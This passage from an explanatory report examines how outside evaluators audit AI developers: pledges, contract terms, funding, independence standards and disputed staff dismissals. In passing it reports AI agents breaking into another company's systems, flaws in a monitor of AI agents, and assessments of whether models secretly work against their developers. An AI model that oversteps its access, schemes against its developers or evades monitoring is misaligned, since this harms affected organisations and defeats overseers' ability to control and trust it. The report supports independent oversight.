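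To separate the effects, researchers would need to vary each change independently. Four changes make 16 combinations, or about 30 factories per combination in a study of this size. That might be enough to estimate the average effect of each change, but probably not how the changes interact. Until someone runs such a study, a company or government that copies only the cheapest part can't assume it will get the same result.

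### What AI companies promised and what they signed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to systems and staff. Altman pledged "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

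At the White House on 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that these evaluators have no uniform set of rules and much less power than the companies they assess.

OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI's staff had missed. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but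 the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. It could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently say what it had removed. Readers of the summary therefore know the review found problems but can't judge how serious the remaining ones are.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

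| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment isn't settled |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
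| Goodfire | Use the models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz considers all four worthwhile but says they fall well short of Altman's promise. He notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and he thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for the company.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects the relationships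 to deepen.

A list of approved employees can bias an assessment even if everyone on it is honest. Suppose 5 of 100 employees know about a problem and the assessors interview ten people. If the assessors choose the ten at random, they have a 42% chance of interviewing someone who knows. If the company chooses, the chance could be zero, and the assessors would have no way to tell.

The publication terms are better than in the summer pilot. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't object just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Information from conversations with staff is harder to publish because Apollo needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence, although it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

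### Two accounts of three dismissals

These limits on conversation look different after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early October 2026. Two of the three had helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside evaluators on that case.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

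The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and did not say what he had done wrong. He said in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers called the stated grounds a pretext and feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut its ties with METR.

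OpenAI signed METR as one of its four assessors in November, so the fear didn't come true, at least not in full. It isn't clear from the public evidence why the three lost their jobs, because OpenAI hasn't published the details of the breach and the researchers have a stake in their own account.

Whichever account is right, employees who saw colleagues dismissed after dealing with outsiders may now tell an evaluator less, and they can't easily tell what is allowed if OpenAI won't say who broke the rules. The company could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator, and by promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

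### Who pays the evaluators

Most evaluators of AI are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). In August, however, it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic, by contrast, directly pays for the work of embedded staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Anthropic says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

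An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need fees from developers, but it still needs access to their models. If METR published something that OpenAI considered unfair, METR could still pay its staff, but OpenAI could refuse to give it anything to examine. A refusal would also harm OpenAI's reputation, especially after a public pledge, which gives a well-known evaluator some protection that a new one lacks.

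In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. This resembles the central pool in Gujarat, except that the factories there had no say in who received the money. If contributors to the fund could choose the evaluators, or stop paying after a bad year, evaluators would depend on the industry instead of on one company.

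Governments could also require assessments and decide who carries them out. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would have the government license "independent verification organisations" to test AI companies. Fathom, the non-profit that proposed this system, helped to draft the bill. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue would otherwise start approving whatever they saw.

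In September, California's governor signed two bills, one creating a framework for such organisations and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills.

A licence or a registry addresses only an auditor's competence. Gujarat's auditors were all on an official list, and they still reported falsely when the factory paid them. Any audit law, including the one in Illinois, should be judged on who picks the auditor, where the fee comes from and whether anyone repeats part of the work.

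### A standard for independence and its critic

Evaluators have begun writing their own rules. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations, published a standard called AEF-1, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. The Forum defines independence, and one of OpenAI's four assessors, Transluce, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

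The Forum asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum wrote that developers shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees and be able to contact the board directly. The company should be able to redact only for a limited time and for a few specific reasons, and funding should continue even after an unflattering report. OpenAI's November agreements don't meet the condition on access.

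Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes on conflicts of interest, doubts that the evaluators are independent at all. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces how wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluation groups, while staff move between all three. He asks how we would feel if the same kind of network assessed oil companies. He is concerned with public trust as well as actual bias.

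People involved in the Forum answered by directing him to AEF-1. He then read it closely and listed gaps in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026):

- The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time. It doesn't ask about a job they left last month, past consulting or a job offer. Some scientific journals ask about the previous four years.
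- The standard bars control by the company under assessment, but not expressly by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, but wouldn't rule out the work.
- Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- An evaluator's hope of being invited back can influence its current findings, and the standard has no remedy for that.

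In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a member of the team evaluating Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He cites the disclosure section of METR's own assessment, so METR appears to have reported the talks even though the question didn't require it. AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover a job offer. But the evaluator decides what is relevant, and disclosure is the weakest remedy available.

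His criticism of the gaps is stronger than his criticism of the funding network. The gaps are in the text, and the Forum could close most of them with a few more questions. The network shows that evaluators have stakes, but not which results those stakes would lead them to favor. A donor with AI shares might prefer reassuring results, while one who gives because AI seems dangerous might prefer alarming ones. To show bias, a critic would have to compare the findings of evaluators with different funders, as researchers have done with drug trials.

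### Access against independence

An outsider without a stake can still be wrong because they know too little. Apollo Research, whose selling point is its independence, concedes that developers have far more context about their own training runs than an outsider could build up. Frontier Model Forum guidance similarly treats outside assessment as an addition to internal work, not a replacement for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI make too little use of non-public information, which auditors in older industries use routinely.

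The formula used above for panels of engineers, which combines bias and other error, also shows how much the choice of estimator matters. Suppose again that the true chance of failure is 10%.

| Estimator | Bias | Other error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider who wants the release | 5 points | 3 points | 5.8 points |
| Outsider with little access | 0 | 6 points | 6.0 points |
| Outsider with full access | 0 | 3 points | 3.0 points |
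| Outsider with full access who hopes for another contract | 2 points | 3 points | 3.6 points |

On these invented numbers, an independent outsider who sees very little does slightly worse than the biased insider, and access matters more than perfect independence. If the hope of another contract produced a bias of 6 points, the last outsider would do worst. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI evaluators, so we can't use the table to find the right balance, but it does show why a company shouldn't claim credit for independence while withholding the information outsiders need to make a good estimate.

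Hiring several outsiders with little access may not help, because if they all read documents the company selected, they will probably all miss the same thing.

Access let METR correct the system card's claim about Anthropic's staff survey, which ordinary readers were in no position to question.

Developers have good reason to limit access, since an evaluator who works with several companies could carry one company's secrets to another. Apollo suggests letting a trusted outsider examine sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. That protects the secrets, but readers then have to trust the evaluator as they had to trust the developer. A second evaluator, under the same secrecy, could recheck a random part of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Much of the work can be rechecked, because a stored version of a model can take the same test twice and a second team can score the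 same transcripts. No one can recheck a forecast of catastrophe this way, so the evaluator should publish the reasoning that led from the test results to the forecast.

### Terms to check in an evaluator's contract

Before relying on an outside estimate, a reader should look for answers to these questions, in the contract if it is public and in the evaluator's report if it isn't:

- Who chose the evaluator, and could the company have picked a more lenient one?
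- Who pays, and do the fee, later contracts or future access depend on the findings?
- Have the evaluator's staff worked for the company or a competitor in the past four years, or discussed a job with either?
- Who decided which questions the evaluator would examine, and which did the company refuse?
- Can the evaluator choose which records to read and which employees to interview, without the company listening?
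- What protects employees who answer honestly?
- What can the company redact, for how long, and can the evaluator say that it has done so?
- Can the evaluator go directly to the board, and publish if the company objects?
- Will anyone else repeat part of the work?
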